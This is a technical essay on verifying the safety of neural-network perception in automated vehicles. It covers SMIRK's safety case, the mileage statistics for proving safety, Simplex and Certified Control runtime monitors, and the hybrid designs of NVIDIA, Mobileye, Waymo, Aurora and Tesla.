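Without the check, SMIRK had too many false alarms. The check reduced them from 330 to 23, but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. As the last row shows, SMIRK with the check fails one of its written requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but they compared the result with a limit of 3%.

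Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman in business clothes. The training figures wore only casual or business clothes, so the check probably rejected the worker because of how he was dressed. It is supposed to reject whatever looks unfamiliar, and that can include people. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection could prevent it from braking for that person at all.

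**Tests of the whole system.** From 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance, the team chose 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. Both count as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. In one of them, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. Braking at 7.5 m/s² from that distance would have slowed it to about 5 m/s. The brakes must have taken effect very late, and the published results do not include an explanation. In 13 other scenarios, with geometric shapes, SMIRK never braked.

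These tests provide little evidence of how the system would perform on real roads. The simulated scenery hardly varies, all pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the only objects that could cause false alarms are simple shapes. Zhang and colleagues found that real detectors mistake poles, leaves and traffic lights for people, none of which were in the test. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the simulator's limits and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Because they published everything, others can find problems such as the 3% limit, and an assessor of a commercial system would need the same access.

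A hand-designed pedestrian detector would also need most of this safety case, including the hazards, the operational design domain and the tests. If the detector had no trained parts, only the evidence about training data would be unnecessary.

### Can miles on the road replace analysis?

A manufacturer could skip the inside of the system altogether and count how often its cars crash. For deaths, this takes an enormous distance. Let r be the number of deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of none in n miles is

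P = exp(−rn).

To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than r, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that this result would have had a probability of only 5% at the rate r. This gives

n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

At a rate of exactly one death per 100 million miles, the required distance n is 300 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

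A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test of 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times safer than human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Software updates weaken the inference further, because the formula assumes that r stays constant. If a company releases a new version every month and drives 10 million miles with each, a version as safe as a human driver has a 90% chance of a month without a death, and one that is twice as dangerous still has an 80% chance. A month without a death therefore hardly distinguishes the two. The company can combine the miles from different months only if it has other evidence that each update did not make the software less safe.

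Such evidence is harder to provide for a neural network. Salay and colleagues point out that training on the same data can produce different results. Any output might change after retraining, so the company has to repeat its tests. By contrast, if an engineer changes the angle threshold in Depth Clustering, they can calculate which obstacles the ground-removal step still detects. New cities, higher speeds and winter weather also change r, even if the software stays the same.

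Less serious crashes are far more common than deaths, so they give useful statistics much sooner. Waymo has published the most extensive comparison of this kind. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes in Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

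Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, although the 85% figure is imprecise because serious injuries were rare. The researchers work for Waymo, and the result depends on how they estimated the rate for human drivers, since people don't report every minor crash to the police. The crashes that Waymo's cars avoid may also differ from those that kill people, so a low injury rate does not prove an equally low death rate.

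Waymo reports 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, and distance is becoming less of an obstacle. The Korean newspaper's report cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in the United States and China in 2025, which would cover 320 million miles a year if each drove 40,000. But these cars belong to several companies and run different software, so nobody can add up their miles to show that any one system is safe.

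Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system that relies on neural networks can drive more safely than people do in the cities where it operates. But the record covers the whole vehicle, including its planner, its several kinds of sensor and the choice of roads, so an engineer can't use it to work out how often the perception system misses a pedestrian, or to approve another company's network. A manufacturer with a new system has no such record and must rely on analysis and tests before the first car drives without a human driver.

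## How can a simple, checkable function guard a neural network?

A manufacturer that can't prove what its neural network will do can still let the network drive and add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network's output while the vehicle drives and can override it. The safety argument then depends mostly on the monitor, so the monitor has to be simple enough to analyse. The out-of-distribution check in SMIRK is not, because it is also a neural network.

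### Two controllers and a rule for switching

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the basic design, called Simplex, in a 2001 article. *Certified Control* (2021), by Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, explains that a complex controller operates the vehicle while a simple, carefully verified controller runs in parallel. The designer defines a safe region, which contains only states without an accident, and a smaller recovery region within it, from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe. When the vehicle reaches the edge of the recovery region, the simple controller takes over.

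Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake, at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car needs 36.7 metres to stop. If the program checks the distance every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. The complex controller may therefore drive the car without intervention until the obstacle is about 39 metres away. An engineer can prove that this rule works without knowing anything about the complex controller.

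The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its main flight controller is complex, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

In a car, the rule works only if the distance is correct. If the perception system misses the obstacle, it reports a clear road to both controllers, and neither brakes. The original form of Simplex therefore does not protect against the missed detections in the fatal crashes.

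### Comparing two lists of obstacles

Perception Simplex, developed by Bansal, Sha and colleagues, adds a second perception system to the vehicle. The main system, called the mission layer, detects objects with neural networks and plans the route. The second system, called the safety layer, runs the LiDAR algorithm Depth Clustering and limits the vehicle to a speed that is safe according to the algorithm's detectability model.

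Whenever either system updates its list, the safety layer checks each obstacle that Depth Clustering has found. If an object on the network's list covers the obstacle, the safety layer moves on to the next one. If not, it calculates whether the vehicle could hit the obstacle before stopping, and brakes if so. On average, detection and comparison together took less than 8 milliseconds, compared with 69 milliseconds for one of the network's processing steps.

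This rule guards against only one kind of error, the network's failure to detect an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the network detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving could cause a worse crash and the safety layer can't determine whether it would.

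For the same reason, the rule would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's system had detected the pedestrian, so comparing the two lists would have revealed no missing obstacle.

### 2,400 simulated approaches

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with Apollo 5.0, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane, starting at one of eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and one of ten distances from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, which makes 2,400 runs:

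- **Main system only.** The safety layer was switched off.
- **Full braking.** The main system failed at the start and the car braked immediately, which shows the best result that braking can achieve.
- **Missed obstacle.** Bansal and colleagues removed the obstacle from the list that the main system sent to the safety layer.

Each run ended in a collision, a safe stop or a safe pass around the obstacle. For this car and sensor, the calculated safe speed was 17.71 m/s. In the 300 missed-obstacle runs that started below that speed, the safety layer produced the same outcomes as immediate full braking. A car could still collide if it started too close to the obstacle. At 15 m/s, braking alone takes 15 metres, so a car that starts 10 metres away can't avoid the obstacle.

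Above the safe speed, the car with the missed obstacle collided more often than the one that braked immediately. Some runs still ended safely, partly because the detectability model is conservative and the LiDAR often detects obstacles beyond the guaranteed distance. False alarms also helped by making the car brake before it had detected the real obstacle.

The runs confirm that the speed formula and the program agree. They provide little evidence about missed obstacles on real roads, because the obstacle was always the back of a car, which is easy for LiDAR to detect. Bansal and colleagues also chose when the network failed, so the runs can't show how often it would fail on its own.

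### What false alarms cost

The same paper includes one test of how the safety layer affects normal driving. The car started at 1 m/s with an obstacle 50 metres ahead in the neighbouring lane. The safety layer caused some extra braking, but Bansal and colleagues found that brief false alarms had little effect on speed.

Their later results are much less favourable. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal and colleagues used a different simulator and TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network. To simulate missed detections, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The obstacle stood either in the car's lane or just beside it, and each system drove ten times in each situation.

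| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision but also stopped the car in nine of ten runs when the lane was free. Each run ended as soon as the car stopped, so the table doesn't show whether the car could have continued. Even so, few passengers would accept a car that makes an emergency stop for most vehicles parked beside its lane.

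Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by giving the safety layer the lane lines the network has detected. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

The safety layer can also report an obstacle to the planner so that it can choose a new path before the car brakes. TransFuser++ can't use such reports, so Bansal and colleagues tested this feature with another planner, which completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in the lane.

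Using the network's lane lines makes the safety layer depend on the network again. Bansal and colleagues allow this because lane detection doesn't use the output of obstacle detection, and because a car with wrong lane lines is unsafe anyway. They prove that the guarantee holds if the lane lines are correct.

Suppose the network gets the lanes wrong and also misses an obstacle. Assume that the lane error alone causes a crash in 30% of such cases, that a missed obstacle causes one in 90% if nothing guards against it, and that the lane error misleads Synergistic Simplex's safety layer half the time. The paper's formulas then give a crash probability of 93% for the network alone, 30% with Perception Simplex and 62% with Synergistic Simplex. The risk with Synergistic Simplex is about double that with Perception Simplex in this example, although the paper calls the additional risk marginal.

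The two errors may also occur together more often than they would by chance. In the test, one network produced the lane lines and the obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data, so low sun or a misaligned sensor could spoil both.

### Verifiable, sensitive and tolerant

Jackson and colleagues had predicted this difficulty in 2021. They argue that a monitor must be verifiable, which means simple enough for a proof or an exhaustive test. It must also be sensitive, so that it prevents accidents under a wide range of conditions, and tolerant, so that it does not intervene when there is no danger. It is easy to verify a monitor that never lets the car move, which is perfectly sensitive, or one that never intervenes, which is perfectly tolerant, but neither is useful. They argue that a monitor needs sophisticated perception to be both sensitive and tolerant, which makes it too complex to verify.

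Their example is a LiDAR monitor in snow, where some pulses reflect off snowflakes close to the car. A simple monitor could brake whenever more than 10% of the points in the lane are closer than the stopping distance. It would then ignore a motorcycle that covers 8% of the points. With the threshold at 5% it would brake for the motorcycle, but also for snow that reflects 6% of the pulses over an empty road. (The paper names 90% as the threshold that causes unnecessary braking in snow, but a monitor with that threshold would hardly ever brake.)

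A better monitor would first delete the snowflakes. The filter that Jackson and colleagues use counts how many other points lie near each point and deletes the isolated ones. They expect such a filter to make the monitor too complex to verify. Counting neighbours is simple, though, so the code alone probably wouldn't. The harder problem is that nobody can prove that every isolated point is a snowflake. A thin branch also produces isolated points, and even a correctly programmed filter would delete them.

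The results of Perception Simplex fit this argument well. The safety layer was verifiable, at least in its central step, and sensitive within its speed limit, but not tolerant. It became more tolerant only when it received information from a neural network. The argument does not prove that the three properties conflict in every case, and Jackson and colleagues write only that the conflict "seems" inevitable.

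### Letting the main system supply the evidence

In Certified Control, the alternative that Jackson and colleagues propose, the main system must send a monitor a certificate showing that its next action is safe. The certificate contains the proposed action, selected sensor measurements and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. The monitor checks the certificate without interpreting the scene itself. If the certificate fails, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

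The design relies on evidence being easier to check than to find, just as checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than solving one. The main system can use any neural network to find the evidence, and an engineer has to verify only the function that checks it.

Each sensor digitally signs its measurements, and the monitor verifies the signatures, so that the main system cannot invent measurements. Signing and verifying 100 LiDAR points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret key shared by the sensor and the monitor, although the tested LiDAR monitor did not yet include this step. The main system can still leave measurements out, so the checks must ensure that omissions never help it pass.

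### The LiDAR certificate

The vehicle may drive on only if the main system shows that no obstacle is within the stopping distance. A LiDAR point 60 metres away proves that the pulse hit nothing on the way. If enough such pulses pass through the lane, no large obstacle can fit between them.

The monitor checks that every point is at least as far away as the stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points do not exceed a set limit. It measures the gaps where the pulses cross an imaginary vertical plane at the stopping distance.

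Suppose the stopping distance is 50 metres, the lane is 3.6 metres wide and the permitted gap is 60 centimetres. The pulses in one row cross the plane at 20, 70, 120, 180, 230, 290 and 340 centimetres from the left edge of the lane. No gap is wider than 60 centimetres, including those at the edges. An obstacle 65 centimetres wide that starts at 121 centimetres extends to 186 centimetres and blocks the pulse at 180. That pulse returns early, and the certificate fails the distance check. If the main system leaves the point out, the certificate also fails, because the gap from 120 to 230 centimetres is too wide.

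The line-segment lemma shows that this works for every position. If neighbouring points are at most δ apart, and the first and last points are at most δ from the edges, then any segment longer than δ between the edges contains at least one point. This is because the next point after the segment's left end is at most δ away, so a longer segment must reach it. Jackson and colleagues also checked the lemma with a theorem prover for rows of 3 to 99 points.

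The paper's argument contains a small error where it extends the result from one row to a whole surface. The rows may be up to u apart, and each point may lie up to e above or below its row. According to the paper, the monitor then excludes every sufficiently wide obstacle taller than u + e. But if the points of the lower row lie e below it and those of the upper row lie e above it, the gap between them can reach u + 2e. With u = 30 centimetres and e = 5 centimetres, the correct limit is 40 centimetres, not 35. The theorem prover couldn't find this mistake because it checked only the lemma for a single line.

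The shape of the checked area is a more serious problem. The pulses spread out from the sensor and fill the lane only at the stopping distance. At 10 metres, the pulses in the example cover 72 centimetres in the middle of the lane. A stationary obstacle further to the side would have blocked some of them earlier, when it was almost 50 metres away. But a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead can stand in the car's path without blocking any pulses. To cover this case, the certificate would also need pulses that leave the lane before the stopping distance, and proof that each was unobstructed until it left.

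The monitor handles snow better than a simple threshold does, because the main system can leave out the snowflakes as long as the remaining gaps are small enough. How much snow it tolerates depends on the sensor. In this example, the LiDAR measures every 0.2°, or 17.5 centimetres at 50 metres, and ten rows of 21 points cover the lane. Two adjacent missing points leave an allowable gap of 52 centimetres, but three leave 70 centimetres, which is too wide. If snow blocks 1% of the pulses at random, about one certificate in 5,000 fails, or one every nine minutes at ten certificates per second. If it blocks 5%, about one in 40 fails, or one every four seconds.

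Jackson and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over several scans. If the monitor rejected only gaps that stay in the same place for two scans, the interval at 5% would rise from four seconds to about nine hours. This would add a delay of a tenth of a second.

But a gap of 60 centimetres is wide enough for a pedestrian. With a limit of 30 centimetres, no point may be missing, so 88% of the certificates fail when 1% of the pulses are blocked. The conflict between sensitivity and tolerance therefore remains, although a LiDAR with finer steps would reduce it. In an earlier version of *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues chose a limit that grows from 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres to 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. They note that this would rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. Richmond's *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for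 Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) claims only "a reasonable compromise" between the three properties, which fits these numbers better than the 2021 paper's claim to achieve all three together.

### The lane certificate

For lane keeping, the main system sends the monitor the camera image and two curves describing the left and right lane lines as seen from above. The monitor first checks that the curves are parallel and that the average distance between them is close to the legal lane width, 12 feet (3.66 metres) on US motorways. If the network follows a tar seam instead of the right-hand line, and the seam drifts outward by half a metre over 30 metres, the lane appears to widen from 3.66 to 4.16 metres and the curves are no longer parallel.

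If both curves are a metre too far to the left, they still pass this test, so the monitor also compares them with the image. It first marks all the edges and bright areas in the image. It then projects each curve back into the camera's view and turns it into a filter, with positive weights along the curve and negative weights beside it. It slides this filter over the marked image to find the position with the highest score. If the paint is a metre to the right of the curve, the highest score is there too, and the monitor rejects the curve. It also rejects the curve if the highest score is below a threshold, since there may be no line at all.

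This is similar to Aly's stripe filter, but the task is easier because the monitor is given the curve to look for. It also has the same weakness, since old markings from roadworks pass both tests if they are parallel and the right distance apart.

The distance check also depends on a matrix from the main system that relates the image to the road. If this matrix assumes the camera is 10% higher than it is, lines 3.33 metres apart appear to be 3.66 metres apart. The monitor has no independent way to detect this error.

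### On a model car and in recorded traffic

Jackson and colleagues tested the LiDAR certificate on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then changed the main system so that it deleted thin obstacles as if they were snow. When they hung plastic cables to represent fallen branches, the monitor stopped the car because the gaps in the certificate were too wide.

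Jackson and colleagues proved the LiDAR monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The part of the main system that creates the certificate has 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many, but 2,064 of those belong to general-purpose software libraries. The team wrote only the other 98, about three times as many as the monitor has. The difference would be far larger if the main system contained a neural network.

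The earlier monitor had 82 lines because it had to sort the points. Now the main system has to deliver them in order, and the monitor only checks that neighbouring points are close enough. Any work moved out of the monitor this way no longer needs a proof.

The lane monitor is ten times as long, at 325 lines of code, and Jackson and colleagues have not verified it. In tests on the model car, they put extra strips of tape on the floor so that the lane detector reported wrong lane lines, and the monitor rejected all of them. It also detected all four kinds of sabotage they tried, in which the main system sent wrong lane lines, a changed image, an old image or nothing. The monitor accepts images up to 0.8 seconds old, and a car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in that time.

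A more realistic test used recordings from a car driving with openpilot, an open driver-assistance program that finds lanes with a neural network. The recordings included ordinary roads and a rainy night. The monitor found several lane errors, some of which were hard to see in the camera image but obvious in a view from above. In every case, openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds.

The monitor also rejected correct lane lines when cars waiting at traffic lights hid the markings and when the right-hand line was too faded to reach the threshold. Jackson and colleagues report that the monitor was right "in most cases" but give no numbers. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which allows 20,000 checks per hour. At that rate, even a monitor that was wrong only once in 1,000 checks would interrupt the drive 20 times an hour.

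They argue that the monitor only exposes an existing problem, and that automated cars may need better road markings. But a neural network can sometimes infer lines that are hidden or worn away, and a monitor that requires visible paint would prevent it from using this ability.

Bright strips of sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like lane lines. Jackson and colleagues found one such image from a Tesla in an online video, and the lines failed the geometric test. For cases where the geometry fits, they added LiDAR points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the ground. On the model car, this monitor rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform, although the tape looked correct in the camera image. The monitor still relies on the main system to calculate where the ground is, without proof that the result is right. The calculation also has difficulty with steep and uneven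 roads.

In *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR*, Chow reports more examples of monitors detecting dangerous situations in recordings, on the model car and in simulation. Like the tests of Perception Simplex, these examples come from people who helped design the monitors.

### When a pulse does not come back

Both designs assume that the sensors work, but they respond differently to missing LiDAR returns. If a very dark car absorbs the pulses, Depth Clustering receives no points from it and can't detect it. In Certified Control, the same car leaves a gap in the evidence, so the monitor stops the vehicle, which is a better way for a monitor to fail than missing the car.

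It also causes a problem on open roads, where many pulses never hit anything. The Waymo sensor is mounted 2.184 metres above the ground and has a range of 75 metres. On an empty flat road, the pulses that return from the ground within that range cross the plane at 50 metres no higher than 73 centimetres. There is no evidence above that height, but Chow and colleagues require the points to reach the height of a normal vehicle, so the monitor would stop the car. If a designer lowered the required height to 73 centimetres, the certificate would no longer rule out a semi-trailer whose side starts 1.1 metres above the road. The experiments with confetti and cables don't test this case.

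### Whether stopping is safe

When the situation is uncertain, Perception Simplex brakes and the model car with Certified Control stops. On a motorway, this can cause an accident. Suppose two cars are driving at 30 m/s, one second apart, and the first brakes hard unnecessarily. If the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the cars need a gap of 45 metres but have only 30. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that wrong interventions are a bigger problem when intervening is itself risky.

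To swerve instead, the monitor would have to check that the neighbouring lane is free, which is a harder perception task. In *HALO* (2025), a safety design for racing cars, the main danger of a false alarm is erratic driving to avoid an obstacle that doesn't exist. A monitor that could steer would also need protection against this.

### Failures that both systems share

A monitor helps only when the network it checks has made a mistake. Its value therefore depends on how often it fails on the obstacles that the network misses, and it can fail on these much more often than on obstacles in general.

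As with the redundant cameras on the freight train, multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor one in 10,000, and the monitor's misses are all dark, low objects that the network misses too. Together they then miss one obstacle in 10,000 instead of one in 10 million, although the monitor still catches nine out of ten obstacles that the network misses.

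The published tests don't measure this overlap. In the simulations, Bansal and colleagues removed an ordinary car from the network's list. Their test on Waymo recordings counted all obstacles that posed a collision risk, whether or not a network would have missed them. A better test would be to collect the obstacles that a current network misses on real roads, including in rain, snow and fog, and count how many the monitor finds.

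## Where do production vehicles combine the two?

Research monitors such as Perception Simplex check a neural network with a function that engineers can analyse. Several companies say their vehicles work similarly, with a trained system that drives and a second system that checks it. Most of these descriptions come from the companies themselves, which publish much less detail than researchers do.

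### NVIDIA in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

At the start of 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced that its DRIVE AV software would reach US roads that year in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network does the core driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack", a set of programs that runs alongside the network, adds redundancy and guardrails. The driver must supervise the car and remains responsible for it. The journalist Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with NVIDIA's Ali Kani, reports that it has cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors but no LiDAR.

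NVIDIA pairs Alpamayo, its family of driving models, with a second, classical stack because testing has limits, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. "We don't know what it can't do," he says of Alpamayo in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026). He argues that engineers can verify the classical stack more easily because they build it by established methods.

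NVIDIA writes in its March 2025 safety report that perception in its DRIVE development kit combines deep learning with "traditional signal processing". More than 20 neural networks run at the same time, alongside a large set of computer-vision and robotics algorithms. An older edition, NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report*, describes dozens of networks with separate tasks, such as finding lanes, signs, vehicles or free space.

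Neither edition says that the CLA's classical stack uses these networks, but it probably does. In a product brief, NVIDIA (2025) shows a modular stack of perception, prediction and planning beside the end-to-end model. A company that already has working detectors for these tasks has little reason to replace them with hand-designed ones that miss more pedestrians. "Classical" therefore seems to mean separate neural detectors followed by hand-written rules.

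One NVIDIA text, reprinted in Self Driving Cars 360's *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On*, appears to contradict this. It describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and includes perception among them. But a neural network can also be deterministic, because a trained network with fixed weights can return the same output every time it receives the same image. "Rule-based" fits the steps after detection better than detection itself. If NVIDIA does have a hand-designed camera detector with known limits, these documents don't state those limits.

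An NVIDIA product page also calls the perception and planning stack "safety-certified". According to the safety report, TÜV SÜD certified the operating system and the development processes to the strictest level of ISO 26262, and TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics. These independent assessments are useful evidence that the company handles faults systematically. Unlike a detectability model, which establishes which obstacles a LiDAR will detect, they don't establish which pedestrians the cameras will detect.

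### How the CLA chooses a path

The end-to-end network turns sensor data and the navigation route into a proposed path. NVIDIA's 2025 brief shows two possible outcomes, a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan", and lists guardrails and a check for anomalies and uncertainty. Company representatives have explained the choice between them in different ways:

- **By confidence.** Huang says that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler stack when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026).
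- **By comparison.** RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path. NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq says this is usually the network's.
- **By veto.** In the example Se heard, the network sees a gap and wants to turn right at a red light. The classical stack knows that the junction forbids this and blocks the turn.

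The car may use all of these, but they protect against different errors. A switch triggered by low confidence would not help when the network confidently overlooks a pedestrian. A veto could catch that error if the classical stack's own detector has found the pedestrian. Similarly, an engineer can write the ban on turning right in one line, but the car has to recognise the red light and the sign before the rule applies.

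RoboHorizon also reports that both stacks run on a single Orin chip, so a failure of that chip could stop both. In a supervised car, the driver takes over. For driverless operation, NVIDIA plans a vehicle platform with two newer chips, 14 cameras, nine radars and a LiDAR, according to Se.

In *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes' advanced new driver assist*, Magnus Östberg, chief software officer at Mercedes-Benz, says the driving software is "no longer on a rule-based stack". His statement is consistent with NVIDIA's account if the rules now check the driving instead of producing it.

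Little public evidence shows how well the combination works. Se noticed a little unnecessary braking and some hesitation during her ride. Hawkins describes an edited 22-minute video of a drive through San Francisco. According to an NVIDIA spokesperson, the driver never had to take over during the drive.

### Mobileye's parallel measurements

Mobileye's early cruise control calculated distance from the geometry of a single camera's image. The company now relies on neural networks for recognition, but it still measures the same thing in several ways. It has described programs that look for whole vehicles, for parts such as wheels, and for anything that rises above the road. To find objects that rise above the road, it reconstructs depth from several cameras and processes the result like a LiDAR scan.

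With a single moving camera, geometry can reveal an object that no detector recognises. The camera from the earlier distance calculations has a focal length of 740 pixels and is 1.2 metres above the road. The top edge of a box 30 centimetres tall and 30 metres away appears 22.2 pixels below the horizon, as would a mark painted on the road 40 metres away. After the car has driven 10 metres, the painted mark would be 29.6 pixels below the horizon, but the edge of the box is 33.3 pixels below. The difference of 3.7 pixels shows that the edge is not on the road, whatever the object is.

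Mobileye uses a neural network to compute depth from its cameras, so this method measures geometry but still relies on training. The calculation above also assumes a flat road and exact knowledge of the camera's movement, and it can't detect a box that has no visible edge.

For driverless cars, Mobileye proposes two complete perception systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and LiDAR. If each system fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating such rates with 95% confidence takes about three times as many hours without an error, so Mobileye would need 30,000 hours for each system instead of 300 million for the combination. As with the redundant cameras on the freight train, this saving disappears if the two systems often fail for the same reason.

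The written part of Mobileye's design is clearest in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that it published in 2017. One of them gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during the response time and then brakes at no less than b, while the front car brakes at no more than c. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the distance is 79 metres. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 19 metres.

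Anyone can check this calculation, but the result depends heavily on the values the designer chooses. It also depends on the perception system's estimates of the distance and speed of the car ahead.

### Waymo's large models and validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis use LiDAR for three-dimensional shape, cameras for information such as the colour of traffic lights, and radar for speed and for visibility in rain, fog or dust. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its many small specialised modules became impossible to maintain, so it merged them into fewer, larger models. It also wants data to determine what is relevant, instead of what it calls "brittle human priors". Aly's assumptions about the width and brightness of a lane line are priors of this kind.

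Detailed maps also show where the lanes should be when snow or glare hides the paint. The car still has to detect a detour or a temporary stop sign, because these may not be on the map yet.

Waymo rejects systems that go directly from pixels to steering commands because people can't easily understand how those systems reach a decision. It has added an independent validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

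This resembles the research monitors, but Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The limits may be written down, but part of the program that applies them is trained, so nobody could verify the layer the way Jackson and colleagues verified their 32-line LiDAR monitor. Waymo also does not say whether the layer detects obstacles itself or, like the original Simplex design, depends on the main system to find them.

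Waymo's low crash rates don't show how much the validation layer contributes. For outsiders to measure this, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer intervenes and how many of those interventions prevent a crash.

### Aurora's proposals and constraints

Aurora, which develops automated trucks, describes a planner that generates many possible paths and uses a trained model to rank them. Written constraints, which the company calls invariants, rule out unacceptable paths, such as those that leave the road or fail to yield to an emergency vehicle. The model can then learn to merge smoothly without having to learn from examples that the truck must stop at red lights.

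Aurora also says that its perception system accounts for sensor measurements that don't belong to any recognised object. This is the same idea as checking the LiDAR data for obstacles missing from the network's list. It matters for a loaded truck, which may need to react to debris hundreds of metres ahead, before any network can identify it.

A rule about emergency vehicles helps only once the truck has recognised one, and NVIDIA's ban on turning right has the same limitation. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

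### Tesla's end-to-end network

Hawkins writes that Tesla relies exclusively on end-to-end neural networks, whereas Waymo uses a hybrid system. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. The system uses mainly cameras and no LiDAR.

"Exclusively" is a more accurate description of how the path is chosen than of the whole car. Code outside the network still has to pass commands to the brakes and steering, and Tesla has not published enough design detail to show which limits that code enforces.

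According to Hawkins, cars using Full Self-Driving have covered more than 8.5 billion miles, and investigators or other sources have linked the system to 23 injuries and at least two deaths. These numbers can't be used to calculate the network's failure rate, because drivers supervised most of those miles and prevented an unknown number of crashes, and the casualty count may be incomplete. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that drivers had to take over about equally often in the two companies' systems, but he gave no figures.

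### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the simplest mixture of the two approaches, and it is in far more cars than any of the systems above. In a typical design, a trained detector finds a vehicle or pedestrian, a tracking program estimates its distance and speed, and a hand-written rule decides when to brake. SMIRK, the simulated braking system with a published safety case, has the same basic parts.

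The rule can be calculated on paper. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v has to start braking when the time to contact is still at least

T = L + v/(2a),

where L is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. With L = 0.3 seconds and a = 7.5 m/s², this is 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.2 seconds at 100 km/h.

A driver can also steer around the obstacle. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 100 km/h, an attentive driver can therefore still be planning to steer when the program would have to brake. If the program waits until the driver has had time to steer, braking may only reduce the force of the crash. Even with perfect perception, designers therefore have to balance missed interventions against false alarms.

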